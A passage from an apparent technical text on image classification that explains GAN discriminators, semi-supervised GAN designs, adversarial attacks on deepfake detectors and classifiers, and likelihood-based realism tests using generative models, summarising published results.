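The first term averages over real images and the second over generated ones. Each logarithm is zero when the discriminator gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches 0. If the discriminator gives real images a 0.9 probability of being real and generated images 0.2, $V$ is about −0.33. If the generator improves until its images get 0.6, $V$ drops to about −1.02. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it.

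Training alternates between the two adjustments. The program draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and changes the discriminator's weights slightly to raise $V$. It then generates new images from random numbers, computes which changes to them would make the discriminator rate them as more real, and changes the generator's weights to produce such images. An attacker with the discriminator's weights would make almost the same calculation, but would use it to change one image instead of the generator.

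Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, so the second term of $V$ is almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore train the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of lowering that term. When the discriminator gives a generated image a 0.1% chance of being real, this change makes the gradient with respect to the discriminator's raw score about a thousand times larger.

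### What an ideal discriminator measures

Suppose that the generator stays fixed and the discriminator can be any function at all. Write $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ for the probability of an image among real images and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ for its probability among generated ones. Then $V$ is a sum over all possible images of

$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1 - D(x)).$$

The discriminator can take a different value at each image, so each term can be maximised separately. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two probabilities and $d$ for $D(x)$. The slope of $a \log d + b \log(1-d)$ is $a/d - b/(1-d)$, which is zero when $d = a/(a+b)$. The ideal discriminator is therefore

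$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

The ideal discriminator gives 0.8 to an image that is four times as likely among real images as among generated ones. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) interprets this formula as a local density ratio. Because only the ratio matters, the ideal discriminator can give a grid of static a probability near 1 of being real, even though the grid would practically never occur in either set. Similarly, a perfect classifier can give static a probability near 1 of showing a cat.

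If both probabilities are exactly zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The image then contributes nothing to $V$, so every value of $D(x)$ is equally good, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator doesn't need to be defined there. A trained network still returns a number for such an image, but that number depends on how the network generalizes from other images, and nothing in the training objective makes it low.

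If generated images follow exactly the same distribution as real ones, $p_{\text{gen}}$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$, and the formula gives one half for every image that either source can produce. The ideal discriminator's output then carries no information. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that $V$ equals −log 4, or about −1.39, in this case, and that no other generator can bring the ideal discriminator's $V$ that low. A generator typically starts out producing something close to noise, so the discriminator is trained on some nonsense images at first, but the generator stops producing them as training proceeds.

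Even an informative output can be misleading, because the formula assumes that half the images are generated. If only 1% of the images a system receives are generated, an image that the classifier gives a 50% chance of being real is actually 99% likely to be real.

### One softmax or two separate outputs

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, gave the discriminator $K$ ordinary labels and one more for "generated", all in a single softmax. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) proposed the same design in the same month. The purpose was to train classifiers with few labelled pictures. An unlabelled photograph can't teach a network which class it belongs to, but it can teach the network that it belongs to one of the $K$ real classes and not to "generated". The loss, which training tries to make small, is

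$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{x,y \sim \text{data}}[\log p(y|x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}[\log p(K{+}1|x)].$$

Salimans and colleagues split it into two parts. One is the ordinary classification loss, computed as if "generated" were not an option. The other is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log(1 - p(K{+}1|x))] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}[\log p(K{+}1|x)],$$

which is the GAN game again, with $D(x) = 1 - p(K{+}1|x)$. Unlabelled photographs enter only this second part.

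Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the designer can fix the score for "generated" at zero. If $Z$ is the sum of $e^{o_k}$ over the real classes, the probability that the image is real becomes $Z/(Z+1)$. For example, if the scores are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", then $Z$ is 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11, and the classifier gives the image a 91.7% probability of being real. The four output probabilities are 61.0% for "cat", 22.5% for "dog", 8.3% for "truck" and 8.3% for "generated".

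Subtracting ten from all three class scores would leave the output of an ordinary softmax unchanged. In this classifier, it reduces $Z$ to 0.0005 and raises the probability of "generated" to 99.95%, while "cat" keeps its 67% share of the probability left for the real classes. The classifier therefore uses the overall level of the scores to judge whether an image is generated. However, a label with a fixed score is equivalent to the traditional rubbish class and has the same weakness far from the data.

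Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, kept the two questions apart. Their design, known as AC-GAN, gives the generator a class $c$ along with the random numbers, and the discriminator has one output for the image's source and another for its class. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, calls these the source head and the class head. Each has its own objective:

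$$L_S = \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{real}\,|\,x_{\text{real}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{generated}\,|\,x_{\text{gen}})]$$

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}[\log P(c\,|\,x_{\text{real}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(c\,|\,x_{\text{gen}})]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $L_S + L_C$ and the generator to raise $L_C - L_S$. The generator's objective therefore rewards generated images that the discriminator classifies as real and assigns to the intended class.

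For ten classes, the last layer of the discriminator produces eleven numbers. Ten go through a softmax to give the class percentages. The eleventh, the source score, goes through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, to give the probability that the image is real. In the earlier three-class example, the class scores were 2, 1 and 0. If the source score is −3, the class output is 67% "cat" and the source output is 4.7% "real". The network can classify an image as a cat with fair confidence and also as almost certainly generated. In the single softmax, a 95.3% share for "generated" would leave only 3.2% for "cat", although dividing by the total share of the real classes would recover the 67%.

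Separate outputs let a classifier score how realistic an image is independently of how clear its class is. A line sketch of a bicycle could get a confident label and a low source score, while a badly blurred photograph could get a high source score with its class probability split among several labels. AC-GAN isn't trained to do this, though, because all its negative examples come from its own generator.

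The class objective also has a drawback for anyone who wants a network to withhold labels from nonsense. It includes generated images, so the discriminator gets credit for recognising the intended class in each one, however poor the picture. Odena and colleagues ran their samples through an independent ImageNet classifier, which assigned the intended label to 10.1% of them, compared with 81% of real pictures at the same resolution. The independent classifier had a harder task, since it chose among a thousand classes and each AC-GAN discriminator among only ten. Even so, the discriminator was learning to label many pictures that another network could not recognise. (The intended labels have another use, since they make AC-GAN's generator a convenient source of attack images.)

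### Why a worse generator can train a better classifier

Salimans and colleagues trained their generators in two ways. In minibatch discrimination, the discriminator compares the images in a batch with one another, so it can detect a generator that keeps producing the same picture. Paid annotators could tell the resulting handwritten digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In feature matching, the generator only has to match the average values that real images produce in the discriminator's internal features. The resulting digits were easy to recognise as fake, but the classifier was better than with minibatch discrimination. With only 100 labelled digits, it made an average of 93 errors on the test set. Salimans and colleagues wrote that minibatch discrimination "does not work at all" for classification with few labels, and they did not fully understand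 why.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, offered an explanation. They first proved that a perfect generator adds nothing to the classifier if the network can represent any function. A short argument makes this plausible. Subtracting $\log Z(x)$ from all the class scores of any classifier, however bad, leaves its class percentages the same but makes $Z$ equal 1 for every image. The network then rates every image 50% likely to be real, which is the ideal answer when the generator is perfect. The real-or-generated part of the loss can therefore be as low for a classifier that labels unlabelled photographs badly as for one that labels them well.

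Dai and colleagues recommend a "complement generator", whose outputs fill the gaps between the classes, where there is no real data. They define these gaps in the network's feature space, the space of numbers that its next-to-last layer computes. Class scores are linear functions of these features, and "generated" has a fixed score of zero, so training pushes all the class scores below zero at every point in a gap.

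If the network mistook a photograph of a cat for a dog, its "dog" score for that photograph would be positive, say 1, compared with 3 for some labelled photograph of a dog. Along the straight line between the two points in feature space, the score would have to stay between 1 and 3. But the line crosses a gap between cats and dogs, where the score has to be below zero, so the mistake cannot occur. The argument assumes that training has succeeded throughout the gap, that the classes do not overlap in feature space and that each has at least one labelled example.

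Dai and colleagues tested the idea on two-dimensional points. They made a complement generator by choosing points at random from a box and discarding those that fell on the data, and the network learned almost perfect boundaries. The remaining points are a rubbish class of random noise, which works in two dimensions for the same reason it worked for Roos's three-pixel images.

For real images, they had to train a generator. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) gives its objective, which rewards variety, penalises images that a separate model rates as too likely, and keeps the average features close to those of real pictures. The method beat feature matching on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 with the same discriminator. *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) objects that filling the whole gap is far too strong a requirement. Its analysis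 requires only that some generated point fall between two real ones in feature space, at least one of them labelled, which an ordinary imperfect generator is likely to provide.

Either way, the goal is to put the boundaries between classes in the right places, which requires images that fall just outside the real data. A realism test also has to reject images far from any class, and good classification accuracy doesn't show that a network can do this.

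Dai and colleagues also describe two errors that feature matching can cause, either of which would make a realism test unreliable. The generator may produce some kind of real-looking image too often. If a frog pose is three times as common among generated images as among photographs, the ideal discriminator gives a real photograph of it only a 25% chance of being real. The generator may also collapse, producing only a few kinds of image. The discriminator then has no examples for much of the space between the classes, and its outputs there depend on how smoothly the network extrapolates.

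### Using the output to resist attacks

Training a classifier to also predict whether an image is real or generated might help against attackers if altered images look more like generated images than real ones. Researchers have tried this in several ways, and this prediction has often helped less than the rest of the system.

In *AutoGAN*, Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov (2018) tested a design on handwritten threes and sevens. Their generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The discriminator has four labels: true three, true seven, false three and false seven. To classify an image, the system passes it through the generator, then adds the discriminator's two probabilities for each digit. For example, if the four outputs are 10% true three, 60% false three, 20% true seven and 10% false seven, the system returns "three", at 70%, and discards its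 estimate that the image is 70% likely to be false.

Lindqvist and colleagues attacked AutoGAN by changing every pixel in a single gradient step, by 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the best case, AutoGAN kept 89% accuracy while a comparison network fell to 1%, although neither had trained on altered images. When they kept the generator but replaced the discriminator with an ordinary classifier, accuracy fell to between 1% and 50%, so training on generated images seemed to help.

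The attack was weak, however. Lindqvist and colleagues computed the altered images from the discriminator alone, and the generator then changed those images before they reached the discriminator. They consider this a strength, arguing that only the discriminator would be exposed to attackers. An adaptive attack would follow the gradient through both networks and take many steps. Lindqvist and colleagues also reported the best result from 50 rounds of training, which favours the method.

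Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers*, kept the extra output as a warning. Their main test used over 5,800 photographs of apples, some with worm damage. The generator takes a photograph and alters it as little as possible, adding or removing damage so that the discriminator will assign it to the opposite class. The discriminator chooses among "undamaged", "damaged" and "fake", with the loss

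$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{undamaged}}[\log D_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{damaged}}[\log D_1(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D_{\text{fake}}(G(x))].$$

The best version was 97.9% accurate on unaltered apples, compared with 98.0% for a conventional classifier with the same architecture. With a smaller architecture, ResNet18, accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 93.2% for the conventional classifier. The best version also withstood a ten-step attack better than its conventional counterpart. But Bischof and colleagues took the label from whichever of "undamaged" and "damaged" scored higher, so they didn't use the "fake" output in that test.

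The "fake" output worked as a warning for random noise, rising as Bischof and colleagues added more, but under the ten-step attack it did not reflect the attack's strength. This is probably largely because the single softmax makes the three outputs sum to 100%, so an attacker who pushes "undamaged" to 99% also pushes "fake" below 1%. The reported correlations between the "fake" output and the size of the model's errors are only 0.08 and 0.10, so it accounts for at most about 1% of the variation in error size, although Bischof and colleagues call it a dependable measure of the model's uncertainty.

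Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, ran much tougher tests. Their task was outlier detection, which means separating pictures like the training data from pictures of other things. Their method, the adversarially trained discriminator, uses a feature extractor already trained on altered images to turn each picture into a list of features. The generator produces fake lists of features, which is easier than producing fake images. The discriminator learns to accept the features of CIFAR-10 photographs and to reject generated features and the features of real food photographs. During the discriminator's training, the program alters the CIFAR-10 photographs to look like outliers and the food photographs to look like CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255.

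The table gives results for CIFAR-10 against eight collections of outliers, under attacks of the same size on the detector itself. Each number is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image scores higher than a random outlier, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | No attack | CIFAR-10 pictures altered | Outliers altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from known classes, in a large pretrained network | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
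| OpenGAN, a discriminator trained without attacks | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| Attack-trained classifier with an outlier score | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| Adversarially trained discriminator | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The new discriminator was the only one of these to stay above chance when both kinds of picture were altered, even though it was attacked for 100 steps and the others for only ten. It still ranked an outlier above a CIFAR-10 picture 31% of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it scored 0.553 under attack, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

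Much of the improvement came from the feature extractor. The score under attack was 0.029 with an ordinary extractor, and 0.511 with the robust extractor but no attacks during the discriminator's own training. Every version in this comparison included the generator, so the results don't show how much the generated features contributed. In the tests, the discriminator was supposed to reject outliers such as photographs of flowers, birds and rooms because they didn't belong to the training classes, so its output doesn't measure realism.

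### Generated images that look real

In 2016, "generated" was a fair substitute for "unrealistic" when labelling small colour images, because people could usually tell generated images from photographs. Salimans and colleagues showed paid annotators an even mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and their best generated images. The annotators sorted 78.7% correctly, and the researchers sorted over 95% correctly. Most image generators now use diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it in steps. People can find it hard to tell these generated images from photographs, but a network trained to tell them apart can do it easily.

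In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024, published at CVPR 2025), You, Zhang and colleagues compared how well classifiers and people tell real images from generated ones. They trained ordinary image classifiers on equal numbers of real pictures and pictures from a single generator. A standard network reached 99.95% accuracy at separating ImageNet photographs from images made by a diffusion model called U-ViT-H/2. As a check, they also trained classifiers to separate two sets of images from the same generator, and accuracy stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing. Nineteen graduate students with experience in machine learning then tried to pick the real picture from each of 32 pairs. They did much worse than the classifiers, even though they could zoom in on large, high-resolution screens.

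Several of the results suggest that the classifiers were detecting traces of how an image was made, and not anything implausible in what it showed:

- A network that saw only a patch 16 pixels square from the centre of each image still reached 99.78%. A patch that small rarely shows a whole object.
- Accuracy stayed high when the images contained only fine detail. It dropped when they contained only the broadest variations in brightness and colour, which carry much of the overall layout.
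- A network separated the images of two diffusion models with similar quality scores 99.66% of the time, while people did little better than guessing.
- Networks struggled to separate images from the smallest and largest models in one family, with accuracies of 57% to 75%, although a standard measure of quality rated the largest model clearly better.

These classifiers' outputs changed between two equally good models but did not change with quality within one family. A measure of realism should change with quality and stay the same for equally good models.

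The result also contradicts the idea that a GAN's discriminator ends training stuck at one half because the generated images have become perfect. You et al. trained a new classifier on images from StyleGAN-XL, a strong GAN, and it reached 99.69%. They suggest that a discriminator has a harder task because the generator keeps changing during training, whereas their classifier was trained on a fixed set of images.

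On CIFAR-10, networks trained from scratch were between 53% and 57% accurate, barely above chance, while networks pretrained on ImageNet were between 89% and almost 100% accurate on the same images. A real-or-generated output close to one half may therefore mean only that the network has not learned which traces distinguish generated images.

The experiment was also easier than most practical detection, so the classifier's near-perfect accuracy doesn't mean that detecting generated images in general is a solved problem. You et al. knew which generator had made the images and had access to the photographs it learned from. They point out that detectors usually have to handle many generators, often without their training data, and that simple classifiers are ineffective in that setting. Detection research has therefore moved to more complex methods, such as measuring how well a generator can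 reconstruct a given image.

### Small changes that reverse the verdict

An attacker can remove the traces of an image's origin without changing what the image shows. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) demonstrated this on a detector trained on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a single GAN. The detector also recognised images from ten other generators and worked well on blurred or compressed images.

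Carlini and Farid changed colour values by at most one level out of 255, which nobody would see. Changing 1% of the pixels made the detector classify half of the generated images as real, and changing 4% made it do so for 89.7%. When they could change every pixel, the chance that the detector rated a generated image as more suspicious than a real one fell from about 0.95 to 0.0005.

The attack also made the detector reject half of the real photographs as fake by changing just under 7% of the pixels. If a classifier refused to label images that it detected as generated, an attacker could therefore make it refuse real photographs.

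Some attacks required less effort or information. A single noisy patch covering 1% of the image worked on generated images in general and reduced the detector's score from 0.966 to 0.085. Carlini and Farid also attacked the detector without access to it. They trained their own detector, which had about three times the error rate, and altered images to fool it. Those images reduced the original detector's score to 0.22.

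Ordinary classifiers fail under attack too, so these reversals alone do not prove that the detector relied on traces of an image's origin. But reducing an ImageNet classifier of the same design to chance took a distortion more than 16 times larger than the one used on the detector. This difference would be expected if the detector depended on faint pixel patterns, which are easier to erase than an object's shape.

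### Training the output to mean "plausible"

A perfect detector of generated images would still be a poor detector of unrealistic ones, since origin and plausibility can vary independently.

| Image | Origin | Plausible as a picture of something? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | Camera | Yes |
| Static from a broken scanner | Scanner | No |
| Convincing diffusion image of a dog | Generator | Yes |
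| Smear of fur with no animal in it | Generator | No |

A detector that checks whether an image is real or generated would accept the scanner's static and reject the convincing generated dog. Rejecting the dog is right for a newspaper checking whether a photograph is authentic. But a classifier that has to decide whether an image can sensibly be labelled should reject the static and accept the dog.

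If realism is the aim, the training label should record whether people find the image plausible, regardless of its source. Convincing generated images then count as positive examples, and photos with camera faults count as negative ones. The derivation of the ideal discriminator still applies. If $a$ is the share of people who accept an image and $b$ is the share who reject it, the best output is again $a/(a+b)$, so an image that seven people in ten accept should get 0.7. A generator can still supply varied candidates, but people have to judge them, which is much slower than labelling every generated image "fake".

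The question annotators are asked also matters. Salimans and colleagues found that the results changed drastically when annotators received feedback about their mistakes, because they learned to spot the generator's flaws. Annotators who are asked whether a computer made an image will learn to look for traces of its origin, as the detectors do. A better question is whether the image could plausibly be a picture of something, among the kinds of picture the system is expected to receive. The classifier should give this answer in an output separate from the class label, as in AC-GAN, so that an image can count as realistic even when its label is unclear.

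Better labels would correct what the output means, but they would leave the coverage problem of the rubbish class unsolved.

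## Scoring realism with a model of how likely images are

A rubbish class and a real-or-generated output both depend on negative examples, and an attacker can search for nonsense that those examples don't cover. A generative model can be trained without negative examples. The probabilities it assigns must add up to one over all possible images, so raising the probability of real photographs lowers the probability of other images. In principle, a model trained only on photographs will therefore give static a very low probability.

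Several research groups have built generative classifiers based on this idea. A generative classifier models $p(x|y)$, the probability of an image given its class, for every class. It labels a new image by Bayes' rule and abstains when the image's overall probability, $p(x)$, is too low. These classifiers reject static easily and have done well on handwritten digits. However, models trained on photographs have given high probabilities to blends of two pictures and to pictures of entirely different subjects.

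### Bayes' rule with a threshold

Take the earlier grid of static, with probability 10^-5000 among pictures of cats and a thousandth of that among pictures of dogs. A generative classifier labels it "cat" with 99.9% confidence, as a perfect ordinary classifier does, but to get there it has to compute

$$p(x) = \sum_y p(x|y)\,p(y),$$

which is about 5 × 10^-5001. Researchers usually give such numbers in bits, where an image with probability 2^-n costs n bits. Good models of small colour photographs use about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 values, or 10,750 bits in all, which corresponds to a probability of about 10^-3237. A threshold of 10^-4000 would accept a typical photograph and reject the static.

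Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, set the threshold from the training images. They compute the mean and standard deviation of $-\log p(x)$ over those images and reject any image whose value is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean. They also check how well the image fits its predicted label. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until the system labels it "dog", a perfect model would still assign the image a very low probability as a picture of a dog, unless the image had become ambiguous. A separate test on the output percentages is meant to catch ambiguous images.

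An attacker therefore needs an image that the model rates as a likely picture of the wrong class. If the model is accurate, only real pictures of that class and ambiguous images should qualify. Whether this approach is practical depends largely on how accurate the model has to be.

### Handwritten digits

In their 2014 paper on adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues ran an early test of whether generative training would teach a model to tell "real" from "fake" data and to be confident only on real data. They chose a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that classifies digits without a separate classifier on top, so that any errors would come from the generative model itself. It misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits. When an attack could change each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 97.5%. An ordinary network had an error rate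 of 89.4% under an attack of the same size.

Generative training alone did not stop the system from mislabeling the altered digits. But Goodfellow and colleagues did not report a threshold on $p(x)$, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those digits the system could have rejected.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, had much more success with a design they call analysis by synthesis. They train ten small generative models, one per digit. Each has a decoder $G_y$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture of its digit. To score a test image as a seven, the system searches for the $z$ whose picture comes closest to the image. The score is

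$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{\lVert G_y(z) - x \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \text{penalty}(z) \right],$$

up to a constant, where the penalty is larger for unusual values of $z$. The search tries 8,000 random starting points for each digit and then improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.

This score can't change abruptly, because moving the image by a distance ε changes its distance from any picture the decoder can make by at most ε. Schott and colleagues used this to calculate, for each test digit, a distance within which no attack can change the label. The average was 0.69, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The calculation assumes that the search finds the closest picture, which they say it nearly always does.

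They also changed the softmax so that confidence falls when no digit fits:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\right)}.$$

For an image far from every digit, all the exponentials become tiny compared with the constant $\eta$, and each digit gets a probability of about $\eta/(10\eta)$, or 10%. A confidence threshold can then reject the image. The same change did not improve an ordinary network's results on unrecognisable images, because its scores do not fall with distance from the data.

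The table shows accuracy after the best of many attacks on each image. Adversarial training means training on attacked images. The last column shows results for a version of analysis by synthesis that first rounds every pixel to black or white.

| What the attacker may change | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | Analysis by synthesis | With rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
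| The image, by a total distance of 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| Any 12 pixels, by any amount | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

Adversarial training protected the network mainly against the kind of change it had trained on. Analysis by synthesis did well against two kinds of change, but it did almost as badly as an ordinary network when every pixel could change by up to 0.3. Half of its labels were already wrong when the limit was 0.23, slightly less than Goodfellow and colleagues had allowed.

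Raw accuracy may understate how well the classifiers did. Schott and colleagues report that many of the smallest successful changes produced digits that a person would also find nearly ambiguous, and Li and colleagues found the same with one of their attacks. It isn't clear that misclassifying such images should count against a classifier.

Schott and colleagues also tested the design with nonsense images. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a model classified the image as a "one" with at least 90% confidence. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached that confidence on unrecognisable images, but analysis by synthesis did not.

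### Photographs

Neither design worked well on photographs. In a preliminary test, analysis by synthesis got 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks exceed 90%. Li and colleagues got less than 50% with their fully generative classifiers, so they ran their main tests on only two classes, airplanes and frogs. When the stronger of two gradient attacks could change each value by up to 0.1, the best of their four designs kept 38% accuracy, the others kept 14% to 16%, and ordinary classifiers did worse. The likelihood thresholds failed to detect images altered this much, even though the changes were visible.

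To handle all ten classes, Li and colleagues trained the generative part on the internal features of an ordinary network. Accuracy rose to about 90%, and the combination resisted attacks better than the ordinary network. But the model then measures how likely the features are, not the pixels, so an image of static with the right features would pass as realistic.

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) explains why fully generative classifiers have low accuracy. Training minimizes the number of bits the model needs to encode images and their labels. A CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 10,750 bits, while a label chosen from ten takes at most 3.3. Ignoring the labels adds only about 0.03% to the total, so training does little to make the model learn them. Fetaya and colleagues got 56.8% accuracy with the plain objective and 84%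 after giving the label more weight.

The same arithmetic weakens the check against the predicted label. For a classifier with ten classes to be 99.999% confident, the image need only be about a million times more likely under the right class than under any other. A factor of a million is a difference of 20 bits in log-likelihood. The log-likelihoods of real photographs vary by far more than that, so a photograph of a cat that is 20 bits less likely as a "dog" is still well within the normal range for dogs. Fetaya and colleagues compared the likelihoods of test images under the right class and under the best wrong class, and found that the two distributions were nearly the same.

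Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the classifier and its likelihood threshold together. One attack used gradients, with an added term that rewarded passing the threshold. It succeeded on at most 6% of CIFAR-10 images, which on its own would have made the system look secure. The other, the boundary attack, needs only the system's outputs. It starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the image under attack, staying where the system accepts the image and gives the wrong label. It succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, at a total distance of only 0.13, but on no MNIST digit.

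The boundary attack has to pass through blends of two images. For 1,487 pairs of digits, the likelihood assigned by the model dropped between the two real images, and every blend passed the threshold in only 0.5% of pairs. For 1,179 pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, every blend passed, and the blends scored slightly higher on average than the real images. The same threshold rejected 21% of real test photographs, so it was worse than chance at separating real photographs from these blends.

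To find out why, Fetaya and colleagues pasted MNIST digits onto backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. A classifier trained on these images was 98% accurate, so the digits were still easy to tell apart, but its likelihoods for blends now behaved as they did for photographs. Most of the bits needed to encode a photograph describe detail unrelated to its label, and a model can use nearly all its capacity on that detail.

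Fetaya and colleagues proved that even a nearly perfect model offers no general guarantee of removing the problem. In a numerical version of their geometric example, two equally common classes of points lie in 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all of class A lies in a thin shell, between 1 and 1.01 units from the centre, but one in a million of its points lies in the ball inside the shell. Nearly all of class B lies far away, but one in a billion of its points lies in the same inner ball. A point in the inner ball is therefore a thousand times more likely to belong to A.

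Suppose the model describes B exactly but spreads A evenly over the shell and the inner ball. In 3,072 dimensions, the inner ball holds only about 5 × 10^-14 of that volume. The model therefore puts far too little of class A there, and it rates a point in the inner ball about 19,000 times more likely to belong to B than to A. An attacker can move almost any point of class A inwards by about 0.01 and have it labelled "B". The move also raises the point's $p(x)$ about 19,000-fold, so a lower limit on $p(x)$ would not exclude it. Yet the model misplaces only about a millionth of class A, so it is almost perfect by standard measures. Real photographs may not be arranged like this, and Fetaya and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of real data or the models contribute more to actual failures.

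### House numbers that score higher than the training pictures

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood it assigned to photographs of house numbers from SVHN. Encoding the images with the model took 3.46 bits per value for CIFAR-10 test pictures and 2.39 for house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigned a typical house number about 10^994 times the likelihood of a typical CIFAR-10 test picture.

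The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images did not cause this. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result. Glow trained on pictures of clothing also scored handwritten digits above clothing, and Glow trained on faces scored house numbers above faces. The effect did not occur in reverse, when a model trained on house numbers scored CIFAR-10 pictures.

Thinking of likelihood as compression helps explain this result, since a more likely image takes fewer bits to encode. A picture with large smooth areas takes few bits, whatever it shows, because each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. A blank image may take the fewest of all. A later paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), reports that the all-black image got the highest likelihood of any input tested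 on the clothing model. A lower limit on $p(x)$ therefore rejects static, which is about as hard to compress as an image can be, but accepts a blank image.

### Typical images

When Nalisnick and colleagues drew samples from the models, the clothing model never produced an all-black image, and the CIFAR-10 model never produced house numbers. The most likely images never turned up, and the same thing happens with much simpler distributions.

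For a list $x$ of 3,072 independent numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, the density is proportional to $e^{-\lVert x \rVert^2/2}$, so it is highest at the origin, where every number is zero. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squares, each averaging 1, so the distance is about √3,072, or 55.4. Almost all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the origin, and fewer than one in a trillion lie within 50.

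The density at the origin is about 10^667 (e^1536) times higher than at a typical sample. But the volume at a distance of 55 is so much larger than the volume near the origin that it more than makes up for the lower density. If the origin is a plain grey picture, the samples are all static, and none of them look grey.

Samples from a narrower distribution with the same centre behave like the images of house numbers. If each number in a sample varies half as much, the samples lie about 28 units from the origin. The wider model gives them a density about 10^500 times higher than that of its own samples, although it would practically never produce one. The effect again works in only one direction, because a model fitted to the narrower samples would give the wider ones an extremely low density. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues partly explained the scores of house numbers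 by how much the two sets of images vary.

The repair that Nalisnick and colleagues propose is to reject images whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. Let $H$ be the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training images. The test accepts an image if

$$\left| -\log p(x) - H \right| \le \epsilon,$$

with the tolerance $\epsilon$ set from real images kept out of training. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the size of an attack.) For the standard normal, the condition becomes ½|3,072 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε. The origin misses the target by 1,536, and typical samples pass. The test can also average over a batch of images, which makes small shifts easier to detect.

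Nalisnick and colleagues report that the test detected several of the image sets that a one-sided threshold had missed, but that its results for the same pair of image sets varied drastically between generative models. They also show that the test can fail when the typical images of another source are a subset of the model's typical images.

A more basic limit is that the test reduces an image to one number. In the normal example, a list containing 55.4 followed by 3,071 zeros passes perfectly, although a standard normal would practically never produce a value of 55.4. A similar construction should work with images. If a model assigns too high a likelihood to the all-black image and too low a likelihood to static, and the likelihood changes continuously as the static fades to black, then some image along the way must have exactly average likelihood. A few dozen measurements would find this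 image, and the test would accept it even though it is faint static.

Some researchers have divided the likelihood by that of a second model, trained on perturbed copies of the data, to reduce the influence of background detail. Others have trained the generative model on examples of outliers. Both approaches can help, but they require the developer to choose what to contrast real images with, and likelihood was attractive mainly because it avoided that choice.

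### Generative classification on ImageNet

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, built a generative classifier for the thousand ImageNet classes. They used a normalizing flow, the type of model to which Glow belongs. It is a neural network $f$ that can run backwards, so every image $x$ corresponds to exactly one code $z = f(x)$. In this classifier, the codes for each class form a cloud with its own centre, and the likelihood of an image is

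$$p(x|y) = p(f(x)\,|\,y)\,\left|\det J(x)\right|,$$

where the last factor measures how much the network stretches space around the image. That factor is the same for every class, so the label depends only on which centre is nearest, allowing for how common each class is.

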